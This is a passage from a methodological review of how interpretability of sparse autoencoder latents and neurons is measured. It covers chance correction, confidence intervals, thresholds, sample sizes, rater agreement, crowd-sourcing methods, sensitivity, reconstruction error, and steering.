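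A unit can also score below zero, as the "taxis" topic did. Researchers should keep negative values when they average. Replacing negative values with zero will make a group of meaningless units average above zero, because the scores that are positive by chance will no longer be offset by those that are negative by chance.

The real chance level may be higher than one divided by the number of options. In the Boltz-1 study, Jedryszek and Crook tried a rule that ignores the protein and picks the example with the most unusual number of highlights. It was right 24.2% of the time. Corrected for chance, the judge's overall accuracy of 34.3% becomes 0.18 if chance is 20%, but 0.13 if chance is 24.2%. A clue like the number of highlights could be stronger for latents than for neurons, so it is safer to measure the chance level for each.

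### How uncertain one unit's score is

Suppose a participant finds the intruder in 9 of 15 trials for one latent. The observed accuracy is 60%, but the long-run accuracy could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 36% to 80%, or 0.20 to 0.75 after correcting for chance. With 30 right out of 50, it narrows to 46% to 72%. A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when p is near 0 or 1. For 15 right out of 15, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 80% to 100%.

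Scores from 15 trials are therefore too rough to rank individual latents, but they can still show that latents differ. If every SmolLM2 latent had a long-run accuracy of 65%, the average in the preprint by Paulo and Belrose, only about 6% would score above 80% in 15 trials, and fewer than 1% would score below 30%. In the preprint, a third scored above 80% and one in seven scored below 30%.

### Where to put the bar

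Many studies report the share of units that count as interpretable, which requires a threshold. In the Boltz-1 study, that share depended heavily on the threshold. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assessed the latents, with no human judges. Each latent got six trials in every activation decile that had examples, for a total of 24 to 54 trials per latent.

Jedryszek and Crook called a latent interpretable if the judge's accuracy was at least 50%, against a chance level of 20%. Even with only 24 trials, a judge who guessed would reach 50% less than once in a thousand attempts. Of the 141 latents, 17 (12%) passed. The study's code also stores the result of a weaker test, which requires only that accuracy be significantly above 20% (p < 0.05). On the same answers, 61 latents (43%) passed that test.

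About seven of 141 meaningless latents at most would pass the weaker test by chance, so most of the 61 that passed probably do have something in common among their examples. But the accuracy needed to pass is low, and it falls as the number of trials grows. A latent needs 9 right out of 24 (38%) or 17 out of 54 (31%). With 1,000 trials, a latent with an accuracy of 23% would usually pass. If latents get more trials than neurons, more of them can therefore pass even when both are equally clear.

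The weaker test is also more sensitive to an error in the chance level. With 42 trials, the median in this study, a meaningless latent would pass about 3% of the time if chance is 20%. If the judge fully exploited the highlight clue, chance would really be 24.2%, and the latent would pass about 12% of the time. The latent would hardly ever reach 50% in either case.

A fixed bar has a different weakness, because many units may lie close to it. A latent with a long-run accuracy of 45% would pass the 50% bar nearly 40% of the time with 24 trials, and a little over a quarter of the time with 54. Fewer trials help a unit like this pass, so latents and neurons should get the same number. One Boltz-1 latent failed with 42%, although known protein annotations supported its description as a detector of zinc-binding sites.

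Comparing average accuracies requires no threshold. Researchers who also want to report the share of latents or neurons that pass can set several thresholds in advance. Jedryszek and Crook repeated their main analysis with thresholds of 40% and 60%, and stable latents still took less effort to search.

A threshold is useful only if the test works. In an early version of the Boltz-1 test, the judge could write only 16 tokens per answer and scored 17% on 20 latents that each track a single amino acid. Raising the limit to 512 tokens raised the score to 97%. Without these 20 easy controls, the researchers might have concluded that the latents had no meaning. A human study needs such controls too, because confusing instructions could also lower scores.

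### Counting units instead of judgements

Suppose a researcher tests 10 latents and 10 neurons, with 50 trials for each, which gives 500 judgements per group. If the judgements were all independent, the 95% interval around the difference in accuracy would be about ±6 percentage points. But some units are much clearer than others, and if their long-run accuracies have a standard deviation of 25 points, the interval should be about ±23 points.

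The first figure is wrong because 50 trials with one latent help estimate accuracy for that latent but give little information about the other latents in the dictionary. For a claim about latents in general, the sample size is 10.

Activation intervals raise the same problem, because scores for intervals from the same unit tend to be correlated. The Anthropic rating study, for example, had 412 intervals from 162 units.

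A simple solution is to average each unit's trials and then compare the unit averages. Another is to resample whole units, as Jedryszek and Crook did for their latents. To compare latents with neurons, the researcher draws as many latents as the study had, with replacement, and keeps every trial for each latent drawn. The researcher does the same for the neurons and records the difference between the two averages. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

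Resampling makes little difference when the result hardly varies between units. For the highlight-counting rule, resampling gave an interval of 22.9% to 25.4%, barely wider than if all 5,640 trials had been independent. A person's accuracy varies much more between units.

Scores also vary between participants. If each participant judges both latents and neurons, a careless one lowers both averages, and much of the effect cancels out in the difference between them. The researcher can then resample participants as well as units. With a single rater, the researcher can't calculate how much another rater's scores would have differed.

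The units may be related to each other, as with Anthropic's hundred or so latents for the word "the", and all units from one network share that network's quirks. A study of a thousand latents from one model has a large sample for claims about that model, but it has tested only one model, so its sample size for claims about language models in general is one.

### How many units and how many trials

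Before starting, researchers can estimate how many units they need. For two groups of equal size, the number of units per group is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² (σ² + v/m) / δ²

Here δ is the difference in accuracy that the study should be able to detect, σ is the standard deviation of long-run accuracy across units, m is the number of trials per unit, and v is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the study would find a significant result four times out of five if the true difference were δ.

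Assume that δ is 0.15, σ is 0.25 and v is 0.24, the value for an accuracy of 60%. The requirements are then:

| Trials per unit | Units per group | Judgements in all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 77 | 770 |
| 10 | about 61 | 1,220 |
| 50 | about 47 | 4,700 |

Going from 5 trials to 50 reduces the number of units needed per group by only 30, but requires six times as many judgements. More trials reduce v/m but don't change σ², so even with unlimited trials the study would need about 44 units per group.

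With 1,200 judgements, a study of 24 units per group and 25 trials per unit could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 or more. With 120 units per group and 5 trials per unit, it could detect a difference of 0.12. Adding units therefore helps more than adding trials per unit, except in studies that need to classify individual units, compare deciles within a unit, or look for a second meaning in the wrong picks.

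The assumed value of v is slightly too high, because very clear and very unclear units both give less variable answers than a unit at 60%. The assumed spread of 0.25 may be too low. The scores for SmolLM2 latents suggest a spread nearer 0.3, which would raise the middle row from 61 units to about 80. Detecting a difference of 0.10 instead of 0.15 would take more than twice as many units in every row.

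### Raters who agree can still be wrong

When a test has no known right answer, as in blind rating, researchers usually check whether raters agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of units that get the same verdict from both raters. Raw agreement can be high by chance. If two raters each call 90 of 100 units interpretable but choose those 90 at random, they will still agree on 82 units on average (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82).

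Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the same way as the correction for guessing:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If these two raters agree on 84 units, kappa is only 0.11. If each had called 50 units interpretable and they had still agreed on 84, expected agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68. So kappa can be low for a group of latents just because the raters said "yes" to nearly all of them. Researchers should therefore report raw agreement alongside it.

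For numerical scores, researchers often use a correlation, which isn't affected by a constant difference between raters. If one rater gives every unit four points fewer than another, their correlation is 1, though they may disagree on half the units when the threshold is 8. A high correlation supports using one rater's ranking in place of another's, but not applying one rater's cutoff to another's scores.

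Random noise also lowers correlations. In the preprint by Paulo and Belrose, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's intruder scores had a correlation of 0.91 with those of QwQ, another language model, and 0.84 with those of people. This difference is weak evidence that the models share habits that people lack, because the models judged 100 trials per latent and the people only 10 to 20. If long-run accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.25, noise alone would limit the correlation between people and a model to about 0.9, even if they agreed perfectly in the long run.

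Agreement shows that raters respond to the same thing, which may not be what the researcher wanted to test. In the word-embedding study behind SPINE, for example, workers often chose the same wrong word.

In the Boltz-1 study, three language models scored 96% or 97% on the 20 easy controls. These scores are weaker evidence that the models can do the task than they appear to be, because each control latent responds to one kind of amino acid, so a judge needs only to spot the example with a different one. On the main set of latents, a rule that compares only the highlighted amino acids was right 36.3% of the time, slightly more often than the judge. In 150 trials where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the other examples, the judge's accuracy fell to 15.3%, no better than guessing.

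Jedryszek and Crook point out that amino-acid identity is a legitimate meaning for a latent. But the judges' agreement provides no evidence that they can recognize anything more complicated, such as the surrounding structure of the protein. Agreement would be more informative if the controls covered several kinds of meaning, including some that depend on context.

### Getting reliable answers from noisy raters

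*Beyond Top Activations*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, offers two ways to make crowd judgements cheaper and more accurate. It tests written explanations of neurons in image networks. Workers see an explanation, such as "lizard", and 15 pictures, and select the pictures that match. The explanation's score is the correlation

ρ = (1/N) Σ (a_i − ā)(c_i − c̄) / (σ_a σ_c)

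where a_i is the neuron's activation on picture i and c_i is 1 if the explanation fits the picture and 0 if it doesn't. The bars denote averages over all N pictures, and σ_a and σ_c are standard deviations. An explanation scores well only if it fits the pictures that activate the neuron and doesn't fit the others. Unlike a list of top-activating examples, the score therefore covers the whole range, including pictures that match the explanation but leave the neuron inactive.

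Labelling all 50,000 pictures in the dataset for one neuron and one explanation would cost about $600. A small random sample is cheaper but may miss the concept. If 50 of the 50,000 pictures show a lizard, about 84% of random samples of 180 pictures would contain no lizards.

Model-guided importance sampling draws informative pictures more often. The ideal sampling probability is proportional to the size of a picture's contribution to ρ, but that depends on c_i, which is not yet known, so the researchers use a guess from SigLIP, a model that measures how well pictures match text. They draw from a mixture of 80% this guided distribution and 20% uniform sampling.

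Without a correction, this sampling would exaggerate the concept's frequency. Each answer therefore gets a weight of p(x)/q(x), the picture's probability under a uniform draw divided by its actual probability of being drawn. A picture that was 20 times as likely to be drawn counts one-twentieth as much. The uniform part of the mixture keeps every weight at or below 5, so a picture that SigLIP wrongly scored low can't dominate the result if it is drawn. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, this method reaches the same accuracy with about one-thirteenth as many pictures.

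The workers also made mistakes, on about 23% of pictures. The second method, Bayesian rating aggregation, combines their answers with a prior probability π that the concept is present. If k of m workers say "present" and each errs with probability η, the estimate is

P(present) = πL₁ / (πL₁ + (1 − π)L₀)

where L₁ = (1 − η)^k η^(m−k) is the probability of those answers if the concept is present, and L₀ = η^k (1 − η)^(m−k) is their probability if it is absent. With three workers, an error rate of 23% and a prior of 5%, the formula gives:

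| Workers who say "present" | Majority vote | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | absent | 0.1% |
| 1 of 3 | absent | 1.5% |
| 2 of 3 | present | 15% |
| 3 of 3 | present | 66% |

A majority vote treats the last two rows alike, although the concept is probably absent in one of them. If a concept appears in 5% of pictures, about three-quarters of the pictures that a majority of three raters marked "present" would not contain it. Bayesian aggregation needs about a third as many ratings per picture to overcome the noise, and the two methods together cut the cost about 40-fold.

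The researchers checked the methods in a simulation and on Mechanical Turk, where nine workers rated each of 600 pictures for each of 10 neurons. ImageNet's labels served as the right answers. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, the 2025 preprint by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, reported savings of about 30 and 5 times and an error rate of 13%, but the estimates have since changed. That error rate came from 300 pictures and five neurons with unambiguous concepts, so researchers who use the method on other material should measure it again.

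In the main study, three workers judged each of 180 pictures for 1,000 pairs of neuron and explanation, at a cost of $2,160. The pairs combined 100 neurons from each of two networks with explanations from five methods. Linear Explanations did best, but no method's average correlation was much above 0.2. Methods based on recent language models did no better than simpler ones, which the researchers attribute partly to those methods' focus on the strongest activations.

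The ranking deserves some caution, because two of the researchers had developed Linear Explanations. The tested version also learns its explanations with help from SigLIP, which sets the prior for each picture in the main results. When every picture had the same prior, the method's correlation on the vision transformer fell from about 0.25 to 0.10. It still came first, but its lead over the runner-up was no longer statistically significant.

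### What carries over to latents and neurons

A low correlation may mean that the unit is unclear or that the explanation is bad, and in this study different explanations of the same neurons got quite different scores. The correlation therefore can't replace a test where people judge the examples directly. The sampling method is more widely useful because it lets researchers show more of the rare, strong activations without misjudging how common they are.

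For the invented neuron that responds to chess and recipes, the 12 chess examples that a rater sees under equal-width sampling represent 200 activating examples, and the 8 recipes represent 5,000. If the researcher weights each example by the number it represents, chess makes up 4% of the total, which is the correct share. The rater can notice both meanings, and the researcher can still report which is more common.

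The intervals depend only on activation, so this doesn't require a guide like SigLIP. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried sampling by activation alone and found it much better than uniform sampling, though not as good as using SigLIP's estimates.

Bayesian aggregation suits yes-or-no questions such as "Does this example fit the interpretation?" Researchers could estimate the raters' error rate using invented units with known meanings. In an intruder test the right answer is known, so researchers can score each participant's pick directly. If they combine the picks first, they measure the performance of a group, which may do considerably better than one person.

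The formula also assumes that workers make mistakes independently. If all three share a misunderstanding, three answers of "present" carry no more information than one, and the probability in the last row of the table should be 15% instead of 66%. Shared mistakes are most likely with unfamiliar material such as code or DNA, where adding workers of the same kind would help least.

SigLIP alone, with no human answers, had only about 15% more error than the human study, so using it as a prior is a sensible way to save money. But if the purpose is to check a model's judgements against people's, a model-based prior mixes the model's judgements into the human result and makes the two agree more than they should. Using the same prior for every example, and for both latents and neurons, avoids this but requires more ratings.

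## What a good score does not show

A careful study can establish that latents score higher than neurons on a human test. People tend to conclude more than that. They may assume that a latent is active whenever its concept is present, that the dictionary accounts for what the layer does, that the latent is useful for controlling the model, or that latents are better units than neurons in general. Neither blind rating nor an intruder test provides the evidence for these claims. (Both can also give high scores to units with two meanings and to latents from a shuffled network.)

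### Examples the latent misses

Neither intruder tests nor blind rating can detect that a latent for units of measurement responds to kilograms but misses miles. Suppose a corpus mentions units of measurement 4,000 times, and the latent is active on 1,000 of those mentions and on nothing else. Both tests start from examples on which the latent was active, so they can show how often the concept is present when the latent is active (here 100%), but not how often the latent is active when the concept is present (25%).

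Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as the probability that a latent is active on texts similar to its activating examples. For each latent, they collected 15 short activating examples, the ten strongest and five sampled in proportion to their activation strength. GPT-4.1 mini used these to write ten similar texts, and the share that activated the latent was the estimate of its sensitivity. The method uses no written description of the latent, so a bad description can't cause a low score.

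The most detailed results come from an SAE with about a million latents, trained on layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Among 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues conclude that "many" interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, but these 82 are only 6% of the group.

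The true share could be higher, because the study left out most of the dictionary. A latent had to have at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens and stay active on at least 90% of its examples after the researchers cut them to about 20 tokens each. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled latents met both requirements. The second requirement is reasonable, since a latent that needs a long context would fail on any short text, but the 6% applies only to fairly common latents with short triggers.

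A low score might also mean that the language model wrote unsuitable texts, so the researchers had people check them. Annotators compared 102 texts with activating examples of a latent, without knowing where each text came from. The set included 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent, 24 real activating examples, and 16 texts written for a different latent. The annotators called 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real examples "indistinguishable" from the activating examples. They rated only one failed text "unrelated", and all 16 texts for other latents "unrelated" or "weakly related". At least one annotator was an author, but the blinding and the controls make the check fairly convincing.

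Having people compare the generated texts with the originals rules out bad texts as the main explanation for low sensitivity, but it doesn't rule out that the latent follows a rule too fine for people to see. For example, the third base64 latent in the Anthropic study responds to strings that decode to readable text. A language model imitating its examples might well write arbitrary base64. Annotators couldn't tell these strings from the originals, and the latent would correctly stay off. Low sensitivity would then mean that the latent has a narrower meaning than anyone had noticed, not that it has arbitrary gaps.

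Feature absorption, which arises during SAE training, can also leave arbitrary-looking gaps in what a latent responds to. A latent for mathematics may stay off when a more specific latent for algebra is active, because training favors using fewer latents. A rater shown the mathematics latent's examples cannot tell that algebra is missing.

Larger dictionaries can hold more of these specific latents, and the average sensitivity of all their latents is lower. It was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often the latents were active. They report the same trend in smaller dictionaries for seven SAE designs, though it can be slight. In the Gemma SAEs from that group, latents that passed the filter averaged 0.984 in dictionaries of 4,000 and about 0.98 in dictionaries of 65,000.

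A person, rather than a language model, could write the test texts. They would read a unit's examples and write new texts that should activate it, along with similar texts that shouldn't, and the researcher would run the network on both. The texts that shouldn't activate the unit are essential for comparing latents with neurons, because a neuron that is active on nearly half of all tokens will be active somewhere in almost any 20-token text. It would therefore have near-perfect sensitivity even if it stood for nothing.

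### What stays in the reconstruction error

Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a useful decomposition: people should be able to interpret when each latent is active, they should be able to interpret its effects on later computation, and the latents together should explain a significant part of what the layer does. The human tests address the first condition and, if the rubric includes output effects, some of the second, but they don't address the third.

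The relevant figure for the Anthropic SAE is the 79% of the MLP layer's contribution that the model kept when it ran on the reconstruction. If removing the layer altogether raised the model's loss by 1, using the reconstruction would raise it by 0.21. To see where the rest goes, write the activation vector with an error term:

x = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i + e(x)

Raters don't score the error e(x), the part of the layer's activity that the latents fail to reconstruct, because it isn't a dictionary entry and has no list of activating examples. If some part of the activity would take many latents to describe, the penalty on activations can mean that the SAE gets a lower training loss by leaving that part in the error. The latents may then look clean partly because the SAE has left out what was hard to interpret.

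An SAE can get a higher average rating by leaving out properties that people can't understand. Suppose a layer carries 100 equally important properties, 80 of them understandable. One SAE has a latent for each of 79 understandable properties and leaves the other 21 properties in its reconstruction error. Another has a latent for each of 95 properties, including all 80 understandable ones. Raters would find every latent in the first SAE interpretable, compared with 84% in the second, even though the second covers more of the layer and includes one more property that people understand.

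*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports explained variance for SAEs on larger models. Explained variance is the share of the variation in a layer's activations that the reconstruction captures. It was 0.70 for an SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and 0.59 for one on Llama 3.1 8B. These figures aren't comparable with the 79%, which measures the effect on predictions.

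A method can do better on one of the two measures and worse on the other. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B with only their most active neurons, followed by a trained linear correction. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, although the neurons reconstructed the layers' outputs much less accurately. Some of what the transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to matter little to the predictions. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the researchers trained the correction partly to preserve the model's predictions and apparently did not do the same for the published transcoders.

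A circuit can also include the SAE's error term. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compared circuits made of latents with circuits made of neurons, and followed the usual practice of including the error term in a circuit if its effect was large enough. A circuit with a few clear latents can therefore rely partly on a component that nobody can interpret to reproduce the model's behavior.

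The full set of neurons has no reconstruction error because it is the layer itself, but hundreds or thousands of them may be active at once. When Ye and colleagues kept only the ten most active neurons at each token, explained variance fell to 0.16 in Gemma and 0.24 in Llama, so a short list of neurons also leaves out most of the layer's activity.

To find out how much of a layer people understand, a researcher could keep only the latents that people found interpretable, set the other latents and the reconstruction error to their average values, and measure how much of the layer's contribution remains. Rating thousands of latents by hand is impractical, but a language model could rate most of them if its ratings had been checked against people's. Raters could also check whether passages with unusually large errors have anything in common.

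### Interpretable latents and steering

Researchers often want to use latents to control a model. Steering with a latent means adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activations while the model writes. If a latent stands for cake, steering with it should make the model bring up cake. But a latent with clear triggers may not work this way, as Arad and colleagues found with the "primary" latent.

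Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested the connection between interpretability and utility across 90 SAEs. They trained the SAEs on three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. The interpretability score came from an automated describe-and-predict test like the one Korznikov and colleagues used.

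Language models also judged the steering. For each of 100 latents per SAE, they rated whether the steered text contained the concept (C), followed the user's instruction (I) and read fluently (F), each from 0 to 2. The steering score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three scores is zero, the total is zero, so a latent can't score well by making the model repeat "cake" over and over.

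Across all 90 SAEs, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between interpretability and steering was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, this means that the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation was positive within each of the three models, but was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and seemed to disappear among those with hundreds of latents active at a time.

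Even this modest relationship may partly reflect the quality of the descriptions. The judge checks whether the steered text contains the concept named in the description. A wrong description will probably lower the latent's interpretability score, and it will also make the steering seem to fail.

To find latents that steer well, Wang and colleagues then chose those that, when amplified, most change the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by about 52% over the best earlier selection method. Across SAEs judged by these latents, the correlation between steering scores and interpretability fell to about zero. For steering, it therefore seems better to choose latents by their effects.

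The correlation compares averages for whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the more interpretable latents within one SAE steer better. To test this, some people could rate each latent's activating examples while others, who hadn't seen the ratings, compared texts steered with that latent to texts steered equally far in a random direction. Using a latent to detect harmful requests would require a different test, which measures how many harmful requests it misses and how often it flags harmless ones.

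### Are latents better than neurons in general?

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, compared written descriptions of neurons with written descriptions of SAE latents, using 1,000 random units of each kind from layer 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. A language model wrote the descriptions from each unit's strongest examples, and another did the judging. The framework produces four scores:

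| Score | What it measures | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether new texts written from the description activate the unit more than random texts do | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Responsiveness | Whether natural texts that contain the concept activate the unit more than those that don't | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Purity | Whether the unit's strong activations are limited to the concept | 0.61 | 0.69 |
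| Faithfulness | Whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write more about the concept | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Latents do better than neurons on purity, the measure closest to what people judge in a blind rating, while neurons do better on clarity, which is more like sensitivity. Puri and colleagues found a group of latents whose descriptions were nearly right but too imprecise to produce activating texts. One unit responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was "belt". New sentences about belts would not activate it, even though its own examples are consistent.

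Neurons may also score higher than latents on clarity partly because of how the score is calculated. Clarity is |2P − 1|, where P is the probability that a text written from the description activates the unit more than a random text does. A neuron that is active on most text can score well without being specific to the concept, as long as its activation is usually a little higher on text about that concept. A latent that is usually at zero can score well only if the texts written from its description activate it.

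The faithfulness scores favor latents for a different reason. Puri and colleagues multiplied a neuron's existing activation by various factors, but for a latent they used multiples of its maximum activation. A neuron near zero therefore barely changes, while a latent gets a strong push whatever the text. The gap between 0.01 and 0.16 may come largely from this difference in procedure.

Increasing the dictionary from 16,000 to 65,000 latents lowered clarity from 0.57 to 0.46 and purity from 0.69 to 0.66. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries divide concepts so finely that the language model describes them poorly. Neuron results also varied by layer, with clarity falling to 0.44 in layer 12, so whether latents or neurons score higher might depend on the layer.

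Ye and colleagues argue more directly for neurons. They found that neurons and SAE latents scored similarly on eight automated measures, with latents slightly ahead on some and neurons on others. In one of the tests, a simple classifier uses a few units to recognize properties such as sentiment. In Gemma, it scored 0.846 with latents and 0.827 with neurons. But it scored 0.798 with units from a network with random weights, so the test barely distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one, and a near-tie on it is weak evidence that neurons match latents.

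They also report a manual evaluation in which people found conceptual units about as easily among neurons as among latents. This seems to conflict with the very large gap between the two in the Anthropic rating study. Both results could be right, since a person may recognize a concept in a neuron's examples even if the neuron would score low for consistency across its whole activation range.

Another argument for neurons comes from circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". The model's preference for the right form was almost intact when about 200 neurons were left unchanged and all the others were set to their average activation. Setting only those 200 to their average almost eliminated the preference. Circuits of SAE latents were no smaller for the same accuracy. Earlier comparisons made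 neurons look worse because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which require circuits about 100 times as large as its hidden units do.

This is good causal evidence, but it doesn't show that people can understand the neurons. The test sentences follow a few templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars". A neuron that responds to both plural subjects and Korean text would still work in this circuit, because the sentences contain no Korean.

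Shabalin and Piotrowski found that some transcoder latents closely copy single neurons. About two-thirds of the way through the models they examined, these copies account for 38% to 83% of all latent activations. They are also the latents most likely to reappear after retraining. When the researchers trained transcoders with 32,000 latents from two random starts, about 9,800 latents had a close match in the other run, and about 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. With a million latents, only about 22,000 reappeared. A latent that depends on the random start can still have consistent examples, so a rater may score it highly even though another training run would not have produced it.

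The copies aren't exact. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical copy was active about a third as often as its neuron. If the copies mostly leave out the neuron's weaker and more mixed activations, raters would find them cleaner. That would also fit the automated result that neurons fall behind when examples come from the whole activation range. But the original network still has the omitted activations, so the cleaner copy may describe what the network does less completely.

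Transcoders also have single latents for some concepts that no single neuron represents. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that track common pairs of words, such as "social security". In Gemma 3 4B, the example that most strongly activated the best transcoder latent contained the right pair 76% of the time, compared with 0% for the best neuron. Classifiers using neurons could still detect the pairs almost perfectly, so a unit can help to recognize a concept without standing for it. In another example, three polysemantic neurons were active on the Russian word for "red", while the transcoder had latents specific to red that combined two to four neurons.

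Combining neurons into interpretable features may not require an SAE. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) breaks MLP activations into groups of neurons that work together. These groups did about as well as SAEs on interpretability benchmarks and were better for steering. This supports using neurons as building blocks, but also suggests that single neurons are often too small a unit.

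Apart from the manual evaluation by Ye and colleagues, the evidence on both sides of this recent debate is automated. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran no systematic human evaluation, but their work makes a more precise human test possible. A researcher could take latents that closely match a neuron and have people judge each latent and its neuron blind, using examples from the whole activation range. Any difference would show what the latent adds to the neuron. The researcher could separately compare latents that have no matching neuron with random neurons from the same layer. Both comparisons should be repeated in early and late layers of several models, because copies of neurons are rare in early layers and a result from one part of a network may not hold in another.
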